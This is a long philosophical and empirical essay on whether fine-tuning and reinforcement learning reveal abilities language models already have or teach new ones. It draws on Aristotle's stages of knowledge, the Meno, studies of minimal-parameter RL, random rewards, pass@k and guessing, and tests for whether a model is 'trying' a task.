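Whether a model can have knowledge matters for personhood on some theories and hardly matters on others. The sixth-century philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and Aquinas adopted the definition. On this view, a sleeping adult and a newborn baby are both persons because both are human and human nature is rational. A geometer is likewise no more a person than someone who never went to school, so a model would not become a person by learning geometry, whether in pre-training or through RL.

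An ability could still be evidence of a rational nature. Thomists infer what kind of thing something is from what it can do, and the argument for chatbot souls that Lazzari examines has this form. The inference works only if nothing without a rational nature could have the ability. Anyone who accepts Tabaczek's machine-based knowledge has already rejected that premise for much of mathematics.

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, defends the older legal view, found in the early American tradition, that natural rights are tied to human nature. He contrasts it with the argument lawyers made in New York on behalf of two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, that chimpanzees should count as legal persons because they are self-aware, plan, communicate and have a sense of morality. The court refused, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Ehrett worries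 that if personhood depends on intelligence, it becomes a matter of degree, and people with intellectual disabilities will suffer.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, takes the other approach and looks for capacities. He proposes three necessary conditions for AI personhood. The first is agency, which means adapting behaviour robustly, in many settings, to achieve coherent goals. The second is a theory of mind, which allows a system to form beliefs about what others believe. The third is self-awareness, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals and change them. Ward found the evidence about existing systems inconclusive, and he knew of no tests for whether a system can reflect on and change its goals.

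On this theory, a learned ability to reason would matter to some extent, because it would help a system adapt its behaviour in unfamiliar settings and perhaps examine its own goals. But a model could prove theorems brilliantly without any idea of what other people believe. Ward also thinks all three conditions together may not be enough, since having a body and remaining the same individual over time may matter too.

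Aristotle's stages help show how the two approaches differ. A rational-nature theory requires only first potentiality, which is being the kind of thing that can come to reason. A capacity theory normally requires first actuality, which means the person already has the capacities, even if she is not using them. A sleeping adult meets that requirement but a newborn does not, and defenders of the rational-nature view regard the exclusion of newborns as one of the best reasons to reject capacity theories.

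## When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

Plato's *Meno*, the dialogue whose puzzle Aristotle wanted to avoid, contains an experiment on whether a pupil already has the knowledge he seems to be learning (82b–86b). To support his claim that learning is recollection, Socrates questions a slave in Meno's household who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides must be to double the area. The slave says four feet. Under questioning he works out that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, so he tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates then draws four of the original squares together, cuts each in half with a diagonal, and asks about the tilted square that the diagonals enclose. The slave counts the halves and finds that its area is eight square feet.

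Socrates says that he taught the slave nothing and only asked questions. The usual objection is that he taught through the questions, because he drew the diagonals himself. The slave had tried only whole numbers of feet, and nothing he says suggests that he would have thought of the diagonal. But he did the multiplications that ruled out his own two answers, so he could already count and compare areas, and Socrates supplied the construction. Socrates himself says that the slave's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only after someone has asked him the same things many times and in many ways (85c–d).

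Researchers who fine-tune a language model face the same objection. The model does better afterwards, and they have to work out how much of the improvement is due to what they taught it.

### The inference from a small amount of training

People usually reason that if a model needs very little training to do a task, it could more or less do the task already. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a careful version of this inference. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and it counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, and the second model's success is not strictly a fact about the first. They see no difference in kind between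 fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. However, if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, they regard its success as indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability.

Fine-tuning can easily use far less computation than the original training and still teach a new ability. A model pre-trained on ten trillion tokens could train on a million-token textbook for about a ten-millionth of the computation, yet a student who learned geometry from that textbook would certainly have been taught it. Similarly, two of Qu's composition-limited models lacked the ability but needed only a hundred combined examples before RL could produce it. Needing only a small amount of training shows that a model was close to having an ability, not that it already had it.

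### A thousand examples, one example, thirteen numbers

The best-known evidence from light fine-tuning began in 2023 with LIMA, which showed that 1,000 example answers could turn a base model into a strong follower of instructions, as described in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). LIMA proposed that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches them which format to use with people. In 2025, LIMO and s1 extended the approach to reasoning, using about a thousand worked solutions or fewer. Another study from that year found that RL can, in certain settings, work with a single training problem.

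The number of examples is a poor measure of how much they teach. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain five million tokens, which is plenty of room for new methods. A single RL problem also gives the model feedback on many attempts, but all of that feedback is about one problem, so it can hardly contain the methods for every other kind of problem on a test.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited the size of the change to the weights instead. Their method alters a table of weights W according to

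W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ) Vᵀ.

The tables U, S and V come from W and capture its strongest patterns. The tables P₁ to Pₙ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many parts of the model can share. Changing one of these numbers moves a large group of weights together, in a direction fixed before training starts.

With thirteen such numbers, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning with the same thirteen numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model has to absorb under each method. An example answer contains a lot of incidental wording, which supervised fine-tuning can't separate from the parts that matter. In RL, all the useful information is in the rewards, which amount to at most one bit per attempt.

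The fifteen-point gain may come partly from how they measured the starting model. Their table of harder tests lists an untrained GSM8K score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work. From that baseline, training thirteen numbers added less than four points. The results on harder problems are better evidence. On AMC 23, a set of competition problems, training thirteen numbers raised the model's score from 30.0% to 54.5%, while full training raised it to 62.5%.

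Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stored the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. With 196 trained numbers, its average gain on six tests was 87% of the gain from full training. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B got only 29% of its full-training gain with 196 numbers, and 70% with 392. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform as well, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems. The size of the update a model needs therefore depends heavily on what it learned earlier, as the inference from light training requires.

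### Measuring the lesson in bits

Examples, computation and trained numbers are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to get a given score out of a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

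The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If the shortest program is very long without the model and short with it, the difference measures how much information the weights contain about the task. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

On some of the tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, got strong results from a model. A model that had only been pre-trained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best score it could, and a gigabyte is a substantial fraction of the size of the models themselves. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same performance. So a pre-trained model may need only a short program to perform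 fairly well, while the last part of the improvement takes something more like teaching.

The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, so a checker had to grade about 90,000 attempts to find the 26-byte program. This does not count much against the view that the model already had the ability. A safe's combination can be short and still take a burglar a long time to find, and the contents are inside all along. But a short program is evidence that the model already had the ability only if the program could not have supplied it.

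Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at the course of the learning as well as its total size. They point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same score before training. To tell the two apart, they add up how much worse the model does on each new example than it will do when training is over:

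EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L].

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The total, called excess description length, measures how much generally useful information the model took from the examples.

If a task has many parts that the model lacks, each new example may help more as the model gets closer to having seen them all. Donoway and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, a few examples can produce most of the improvement by showing which of several things the model should do. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", for "2 × 2" or for a remark that the sum is easy, and a single example shows which one the questioner wants. When only one of m equally likely rules fits an example, that example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models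 learn the format of an answer early and quickly, which can look like the recovery of a hidden ability.

These arguments rest on simplified mathematical models of learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* offers some support from a real language model. This 2026 study trained a model on the code numbers a medical catalogue assigns to its terms. The model learned a code fastest if it could already produce it some of the time. The codes are arbitrary, so the model could not have worked them out, and quick learning was a good sign that it had seen them before. Mathematics is harder to judge because a model can work out a right answer it has never seen.

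### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what RL adds on problems that the base model usually fails. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL on competition mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning first. They then tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with sixteen attempts at each. RL raised the share solved on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

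Power sampling, which came close to RL in Karan and Du's experiments, gave no consistent improvement on the 2024 and 2025 problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On the 2025 problems it beat ordinary sampling (13.8% against 9.6%), but always taking the most probable token did about as well (13.3%). On the 2024 problems it was no better than ordinary sampling. It also nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion, from 12% to 22%. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling, and low temperature alone had produced most of the gain in Karan and Du's study. On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling still added two to four points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, well short of what RL added.

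Their main experiment combined the two models within a single answer. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the text so far. If their most probable tokens differed, the program used the RL model's choice; otherwise, the base model sampled as usual. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer. The table gives the results as percentages of the 120 problems.

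| Who wrote the answer | Solved on one attempt | Solved within sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of RL's single-attempt gain. The opening word alone recovered 35%, much less than Wang and colleagues' opening cues achieved on easier problems. The tokens borrowed later added another 5.2 points.

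The middle row of the table helps to explain those 5.2 points. Where the two models disagree, the program stops picking at random and uses the RL model's token, and either change might have helped. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the random picking but used the base model's most probable token, they got less than a third of the extra gain. Most of it therefore depended on using the RL model's token.

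Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed all sixteen times. Three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, many of them changes of phrasing. Only about 2% were numbers, and another 2% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". Some of the pauses came at useful moments. In one answer, a borrowed "Wait" just after the base model had added up a total led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. But the word doesn't help by itself. When a simple rule inserted "Wait" at places where the RL model often used it, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. When the answer also opened with "Alright", the score fell to 0.3%.

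The base model's uncertainty was a very good guide to where RL had changed the predictions most. So the information about where to take care was largely there before RL, but the base model couldn't reliably choose well at those points. The slave was in a similar position after his second wrong answer, when he could tell that he was stuck but not which line to draw.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar findings. They trained models only at points where the model was uncertain, using contrasts drawn from the base model's own attempts, and matched or beat RL on mathematics tests with far less computation. They conclude that RL selects among tokens the base model already favours and does not teach it a capability. Their result shows that RL is unnecessary for these gains. It is weaker evidence that RL taught the model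 nothing, because learning when to take a familiar step also counts as learning, as in Park and colleagues' experiment.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. With 256 attempts per problem, their base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so RL had not enabled the model to solve more problems. A combination of the two solved 67.5%. They note that this higher score doesn't show that RL created lines of reasoning the base model could never produce, because the combination is different from either model, and no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model can write.

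### Right answers that the checker missed

Some of what RL adds in these experiments has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at thirteen points during RL using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activity from all thirteen points so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

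RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as those that respond to paragraph breaks, new steps and the symbols around a formula. Du and colleagues scored the answers both strictly, accepting a right answer only inside the tags needed to earn the RL reward, and leniently, accepting it anywhere. RL raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one problem, the starting model correctly worked out the answer, 7, but got no credit because it left off the tags. When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened the layout features in the starting model, it did about as well as the RL model on both measures.

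They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that the base version of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always took the most probable token, and that its RL version got right. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 ordinary attempts, which supports the view that the ability was already there. But these problems were not very hard for the base model. On average it solved them on 23.5% of its attempts, and four attempts were enough for 60% of them. A test of such problems could not show whether RL helps with problems that the base model almost never solves.

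Longer training gave a different result. When Du and colleagues continued RL on the first model for another 2,000 steps, without letting the updates shrink, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better tags cannot explain that gain, because lenient marking ignores them. The researchers also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of layout features made almost no difference. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the starting model recovered only about 6 points, compared with 34 from RL. Those features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but gradually faded in the starting model. So RL seems to have taught the model to keep a calculation going, which a fixed boost to its internal activity could not do.

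### What each intervention supplies

A rough way to compare these interventions is to count the bits each can supply. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. The table applies this limit to the opening cues and the borrowed tokens, and includes the thirteen trained numbers for comparison.

| Intervention | Most information it can carry | Chosen with the problem in view? |
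|---|---|---|
| Opening cue of two tokens | 33 bits | No |
| Thirteen trained numbers | 208 bits | No |
| About 250 borrowed tokens per answer | About 4,150 bits | Yes |

Choosing which 250 places to borrow at in an answer of about 6,200 tokens could also add roughly 1,500 bits of information. These are upper limits, and the real amounts are probably much lower because the RL model often has only a few sensible tokens to choose from.

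All these amounts are tiny compared with a model's weights. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which needs only ten bits, so two tokens chosen for the problem could easily give the answer away. In Harding and Sharadin's example, the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gets the sum right without doing any addition, as changing 23 to 24 would show. Socrates' hint was also small. "Use the diagonal" has sixteen characters and would fit into Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes.

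Whether an intervention depends on the problem matters more than how small it is. "Alright" was the same for all 120 problems, so it carried no information about any of their answers. The thirteen numbers were also the same for every question. Spread over GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, they hold about a sixth of a bit per problem, far too little to store the answers. In both cases, whatever distinguishes one solution from another must have come from the model and the question. But the RL model selected the borrowed tokens based on the problem and everything written so far, so those tokens could carry an entire solution. The success of the combined answers therefore does not show that the base model could have reached them by itself, even though it generated 96% of the words.

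However, the 4,150 bits don't measure what RL taught, because the RL model worked out its choices afresh for each problem, mostly with abilities it had before RL. Morris and colleagues' 208 bits must also have changed a great many choices in each answer. A small change to the weights can have large effects in every answer if the rest of the model can use it.

Even an intervention that is the same for every problem can teach something. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, replacing the larger with the remainder, and repeating until nothing is left over. A pupil who can divide but has never heard of the method gains a new ability from that one sentence, which applies unchanged to every pair of numbers. To rule out this kind of teaching, a researcher can ask whether something without the relevant content would have worked equally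 well. Opening cues pass this test, since "chicken" worked in place of "Okay" once the training text had paired it with solutions. The diagonal fails because hardly any other line would have helped the slave. The borrowed tokens also fail because the base model's own top choices in the same places helped much less. Nobody has yet shown what the thirteen numbers encode, so it is unclear whether they set a style or encode a rule.

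### Rewards given at random

Socrates also revealed which answers were right whenever he moved on from a right answer and lingered over a wrong one. In RL, the reward gives this information explicitly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed it by rewarding attempts at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. They prove that such rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model's earlier training, the prompts and repeated practice.

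They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training and gave each one 500 steps of RL on made-up arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither true nor random rewards made any real difference. At the end of pre-training, after nearly 3.9 trillion tokens, the model scored 2.5% before RL. True rewards added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the model scored 13.5% before RL, and random rewards alone added an average of 26.8 points.

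A low score can be a poor guide to a model's ability. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training got almost everything wrong at first, but it became good at the task when its only feedback was whether its own attempts were right or wrong. The earlier checkpoint learned nothing from the same feedback. In another comparison, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards. The procedure was the same for both, so the difference must come from what they had learned beforehand.

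In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues removed the problems as well, replacing each training question with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, one checkpoint from mid-training rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. In the best run, the model saw no real problems and received no information about which answers were right, so it is hard to see how the training could have taught it arithmetic. Choosing the best run does use the correct answers, but picking one of 32 supplies only five bits of information.

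The effect is unreliable, though. The large average gain at the start of mid-training, 26.8 points, came from four runs out of eight. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three. A settled state should not come and go from one checkpoint to the next, so a failure to improve under random rewards is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Mao and colleagues also allow that the successful runs may have taught the model only a more dependable way of picking its tokens. They would expect a model with knowledge to answer consistently when someone rewords the question, and higher scores alone do not show this consistency.

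## Whether a correct answer shows knowledge, luck or another's guidance

In *Nicomachean Ethics* II 4, Aristotle says that a person can produce something grammatical "by chance or at the suggestion of another", and that he is a grammarian only if he does it from the grammatical knowledge in himself. Aristotle is answering an objection to his claim that people become just by doing just things. The objection is that anyone who does just things would seem to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar.

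Aristotle says that a just person has to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. For arts such as grammar, he requires only the knowledge, because the products of an art "have their goodness in themselves". So the fact that a model does not choose its proofs or care about them doesn't count against its knowledge of mathematics. However, a good product doesn't show where it came from, since a sentence is just as grammatical if somebody whispered it to the writer.

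In *Nicomachean Ethics* VII 3, Aristotle discusses people who recite things they do not fully know at that moment. To explain how someone can act against his own knowledge, he compares a man overcome by passion to one who is asleep, mad or drunk. Such a man has knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another, and he may still recite scientific proofs or verses by the philosopher Empedocles. People who have just begun a science can also string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because "it has to become part of themselves", and that takes time.

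A drunk geometer will be able to use her geometry again once she is sober, while a beginner still has to learn it. Yet both could recite the same proof word for word, so even a flawless proof does not by itself show which of Aristotle's stages someone has reached. Most tests of language models provide less evidence than a proof does, because researchers mark only the final answer.

### Right answers by chance

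Because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, someone who guesses at random has one chance in a thousand on each attempt, so the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23.

On a test of thirty problems, a blind guesser would solve about seven. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the guesser's chance of solving each one rises to 64%, or about 19 problems in total. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, the RL model also solved 19, while the base model solved 23.

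The lists of solved problems make blind guessing an unlikely explanation for either model's results. All nineteen problems the RL model solved were among the base model's 23. Two blind guessers with those totals would share about fifteen problems on average, and would have only about a one in 6,000 chance of sharing all nineteen. So some problems were easier than others for both models, though they may only have been easier to guess. If a problem has just fifty plausible answers, picking among them at random has a more than 99% chance of producing the correct one within 256 attempts.

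Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems that a model could get right by guessing. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each AIME problem many times without any working, and dropped the problems it got right occasionally, but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They kept the problems it often got right, reasoning that these were probably easy. Eighteen of the thirty problems remained, and the comparison between the base model and the RL model changed little. They also point out that luck matters far less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

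A simpler precaution is to require more than one success. If a blind guesser needs two right answers in 256 attempts, its chance of passing an AIME problem falls from 23% to under 3%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) recommends a similar precaution for multiple-choice tests. With five options, a guesser has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, but only about one chance in ten million of being right every time. Repeated success doesn't rule out memory, though, since a model that has stored an answer can give it every time.

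These calculations assume independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes about the usual formula for pass@k. The slave's attempts in the *Meno* were not independent, because Socrates responded to each one before the next.

Even when the attempts are independent, pass@k depends on someone who has the answer key. A random number generator would solve 99% of AIME problems within about 4,600 attempts each, but nobody could tell which attempts were right without knowing the answers or being able to check them. Choosing one attempt out of 256 can supply up to eight bits of information, and an AIME answer contains only about ten. So a researcher who judges a model by its best attempt may be adding much of her own knowledge to the result. Such a result combines luck and guidance, so a high score at large k is especially weak evidence that the model has the knowledge.

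### Right answers from faulty steps

A model can also reason badly and still reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by Qwen2.5-7B as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them shows how hard it is to judge whether reasoning is correct. In that problem, all 900 residents of a town own a bag of sweets, and some also own a diamond ring, a set of golf clubs or a garden spade. Of the residents, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three. The question is how many own all four.

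If we add up the owners of each thing, we get 2,024. This sum counts a resident with two things twice, a resident with three things three times, and so on. Removing the extra counts gives

900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X,

where X is the number of residents with all four things. So X is 73.

The model wrote this equation at the start, but made arithmetic mistakes and got a negative number of residents. It wrote that this was impossible and began again. Its second try ended in "900 = 1924", which it also rejected. On its third try, it gave the sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the amount to subtract as 805 instead of 905. Both numbers were 100 too low, so the mistakes cancelled out and the model got 73.

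A guesser would not have found the right equation or rejected two impossible results, so the answer was not pure luck. But the arithmetic contains mistakes, and anyone marking it line by line would have to fail the solution. The second example, about placing digits in a grid, has no such mistakes, although the model asserts one important step without justifying it.

For a broader check, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the AIME problems that remained after the filter and that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had seven such problems. One was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The RL model had six such problems, and four had at least one sound solution. This is useful evidence against pure luck, but it covers very few problems.

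Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of check on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts an attempt only if the final answer is right and the written reasoning is accurate and complete. It is otherwise calculated in the same way as pass@k. If 10 of 1,024 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, pass@k for 256 attempts is about 94% and CoT-Pass@K is about 44%.

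Yue and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-32B, given enough attempts, overtook an RL model made from it on AIME 2024. Wen and colleagues compared the same two models. The base model again caught up when they counted only final answers, but when they also required sound reasoning, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to have been in the base model's training data. Wen and colleagues also read many of the solutions themselves and found that the base model often reached right answers through faulty reasoning.

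RL's advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 23, because the base model could solve most problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes a lot of physics, the RL model showed no improvement. The stricter measure therefore weakens the case that base models can already solve hard competition problems, but gives some support to that case for easier ones.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used another language model, with eight billion weights, to judge the reasoning. It judged each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, accepting a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. The judge had learned from a reasoning model's solutions, so it might favour that style. Requiring complete solutions may also count against a base model that skips steps, although geometers often skip steps that they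 know how to fill in.

### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning

It is unclear from these results why training would improve the steps. According to *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), most RL of this kind rewards only the final answer and gives no direct guidance about the steps.

Wen and colleagues offer a short proof. Suppose that a share p of the model's attempts have sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with a lower probability β. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. Compared with that average, a sound attempt does better by

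(1 − p)(α − β)

and an unsound one does worse by p(α − β). RL strengthens attempts that beat the average, so on the whole it makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts then beat it by 0.64 on average, and unsound ones fall short by 0.16.

The proof is about averages, so it doesn't protect against an individual lucky attempt. An unsound solution with the right answer gets a reward of 1, just as a sound one does, and training strengthens both by the same amount. Wen and colleagues accept that RL could reinforce a bad habit from pre-training if it often happens to give right answers. When they repeated the training themselves, the model soon got nearly all the easier training problems right, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning. Aristotle's learner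 is in much the same position, since he can write correctly before he knows grammar.

Sound steps might not be enough either. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI 3, Aristotle describes scientific knowledge as a settled state of being able to demonstrate things, and adds that we have it only accidentally unless we know the starting points better than the conclusion. A model that has memorised the answer to an old competition problem could write plausible steps that lead to it. It would then be relying on the conclusion more than on the premises, and a judge could not detect this from the finished solution alone.

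### Help from the prompt

Aristotle names two ways to answer correctly without knowledge, by chance and at another person's suggestion. A language model always works from a prompt, so nearly everything it writes is in some sense at another's suggestion. Whether a correct answer shows knowledge therefore depends partly on what the prompt contains.

Some prompts only specify the task. "Add these numbers", for example, leaves the addition to the model. Other prompts contain the answer, so a model can succeed by copying it. Worked examples are harder to classify because they can both specify the task and supply a method.

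Suppose a prompt includes a worked problem in which two-thirds of a school's students take music, and the solution divides the number of music students by 2 and multiplies by 3. The next question concerns another school, where three-quarters take music and there are 900 music students. A model that repeats the operations will divide by 2, multiply by 3 and get 1,350, while one that can follow the reasoning will divide by 3, multiply by 4 and get 1,200. The right answer shows that the model did more than copy. But it could still have learned the method from the example, so a researcher would also have to try the question without the example, or with an example on another subject.

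Harding and Sharadin suggest that giving a model a few examples mostly gets it to attempt the intended task instead of a different one, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it was already attempting. The distinction is sensible, but using it requires knowing when a model is attempting a task, which is the main subject of their paper.

### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

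Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means for someone to be able to do a thing she isn't doing. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces one popular answer, the "simple conditional analysis", to David Hume and G. E. Moore. It holds that a person can do something when she would do it if she chose to. Jaster rejects this and argues that someone has an ability when she succeeds in a large enough proportion of possible situations. She also allows for abilities that people exercise without any intention, such as reading a street sign they happen to pass.

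Harding and Sharadin's account of language models keeps the conditional and adds a requirement of reliability. It says that a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across problems of the relevant kind:

if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

They call this "trying" for convenience, without assuming that the model has intentions. Each part of the definition addresses a different way a result can mislead.

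A single impressive answer is weak evidence about any model because it could be luck, which we can rule out by checking whether the model answers reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary. Like a model with random weights, UNIFORM gives every correct answer some tiny probability, yet they think it has hardly any abilities.

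The reference to background conditions deals with unlucky failures. Harding and Sharadin use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what she actually does on an occasion. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking tokens. Power sampling and opening cues therefore change the conditions without changing the model's competence.

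Competence and performance are close to Aristotle's first and second actuality, and Kevin in the dark is rather like the sleeping geometer. But Harding and Sharadin count anything a model can do as competence, whether it learned the ability or had it from the start, whereas Aristotle's settled state is something the knower has acquired.

The clause about trying deals with coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has memorised which ones are forgeries. Or he might be sorting them by wear, in a collection where all the worn ones happen to be forgeries. He would succeed reliably in both cases without being able to detect a forgery.

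Harding and Sharadin describe a real case of the second kind. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Other researchers found that it relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion if most of its words appeared in the premises. By that rule, "the nurse thanked the pilot" would follow from "the pilot thanked the nurse". When these researchers wrote new examples for which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's scores fell.

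### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Harding and Sharadin propose changing a model's input in two ways to find out what it is trying to do. If the model is doing the task, changing the problem should change the output, while changes that leave the problem the same should make no difference. A model that is adding should answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and give the same answer when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

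They then apply this test to two misleading prompts. In the first, the model is told to output 57 whatever the question. It fails the first half of the test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. In the second, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57. It fails the other half because a harmless change, such as writing "plus" instead of the symbol, is likely to produce a different number.

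The test can also support the rival explanation that the model was only following an instruction to output 57. If so, changing 57 to 58 in the instruction should change the answer too. A model can also attempt the sum and get it wrong. Its mistakes would still vary with the numbers in the question, whereas a model that ignored the question would not be attempting the sum at all.

A researcher can test an ability by posing many problems under several sets of background conditions, discarding the outputs that were not attempts, and measuring how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin warn that any conclusion about the ability is shaky if few outputs remain. Llama-3.1-8B usually gave no recognisable answer to Wang and colleagues' main prompt. Discarding those outputs might improve its success rate, but would leave little evidence that it could reason.

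### The test applied to an opening cue

With the cue "Okay", Olmo-3-7B correctly answered that a school has 1,251 students if 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music. To apply the test, a researcher would keep the cue and change the problem. If 840 students took music, the answer should become 1,260. If the 834 students were three-quarters of the school, the answer should become 1,112. Calling the students "pupils" should leave the answer at 1,251.

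The experiments by Wang and colleagues cover only part of this test. Given the same cue for every problem, the model got 78% of the MATH-500 problems right, which is good evidence that its answers depended on the relevant features of each problem.

There is less evidence about harmless changes. Changing the surrounding prompt greatly lowered the score of the RL version of Olmo-3-7B, although the cue then restored it. A test of the ability would also have to reword the problems themselves, to help rule out memory. For example, if the model had memorised the school problem, it would probably give 1,251 when the number of music students was 840.

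The cue has to stay fixed during the test. Changing it from "Okay" to "Answer" changed the model's answer from 1,251 to 1,002, although the mathematics was the same. If we treated the cue as part of the input that ought not to matter, the model would fail. Harding and Sharadin would presumably treat it as a background condition, and they require the model to succeed under only one set of conditions. By their standard, Olmo-3-7B could probably solve problems as hard as those in MATH-500 before RL. It could not yet solve AIME problems in general, since even with the cue it solved only 23% of them on a single attempt.

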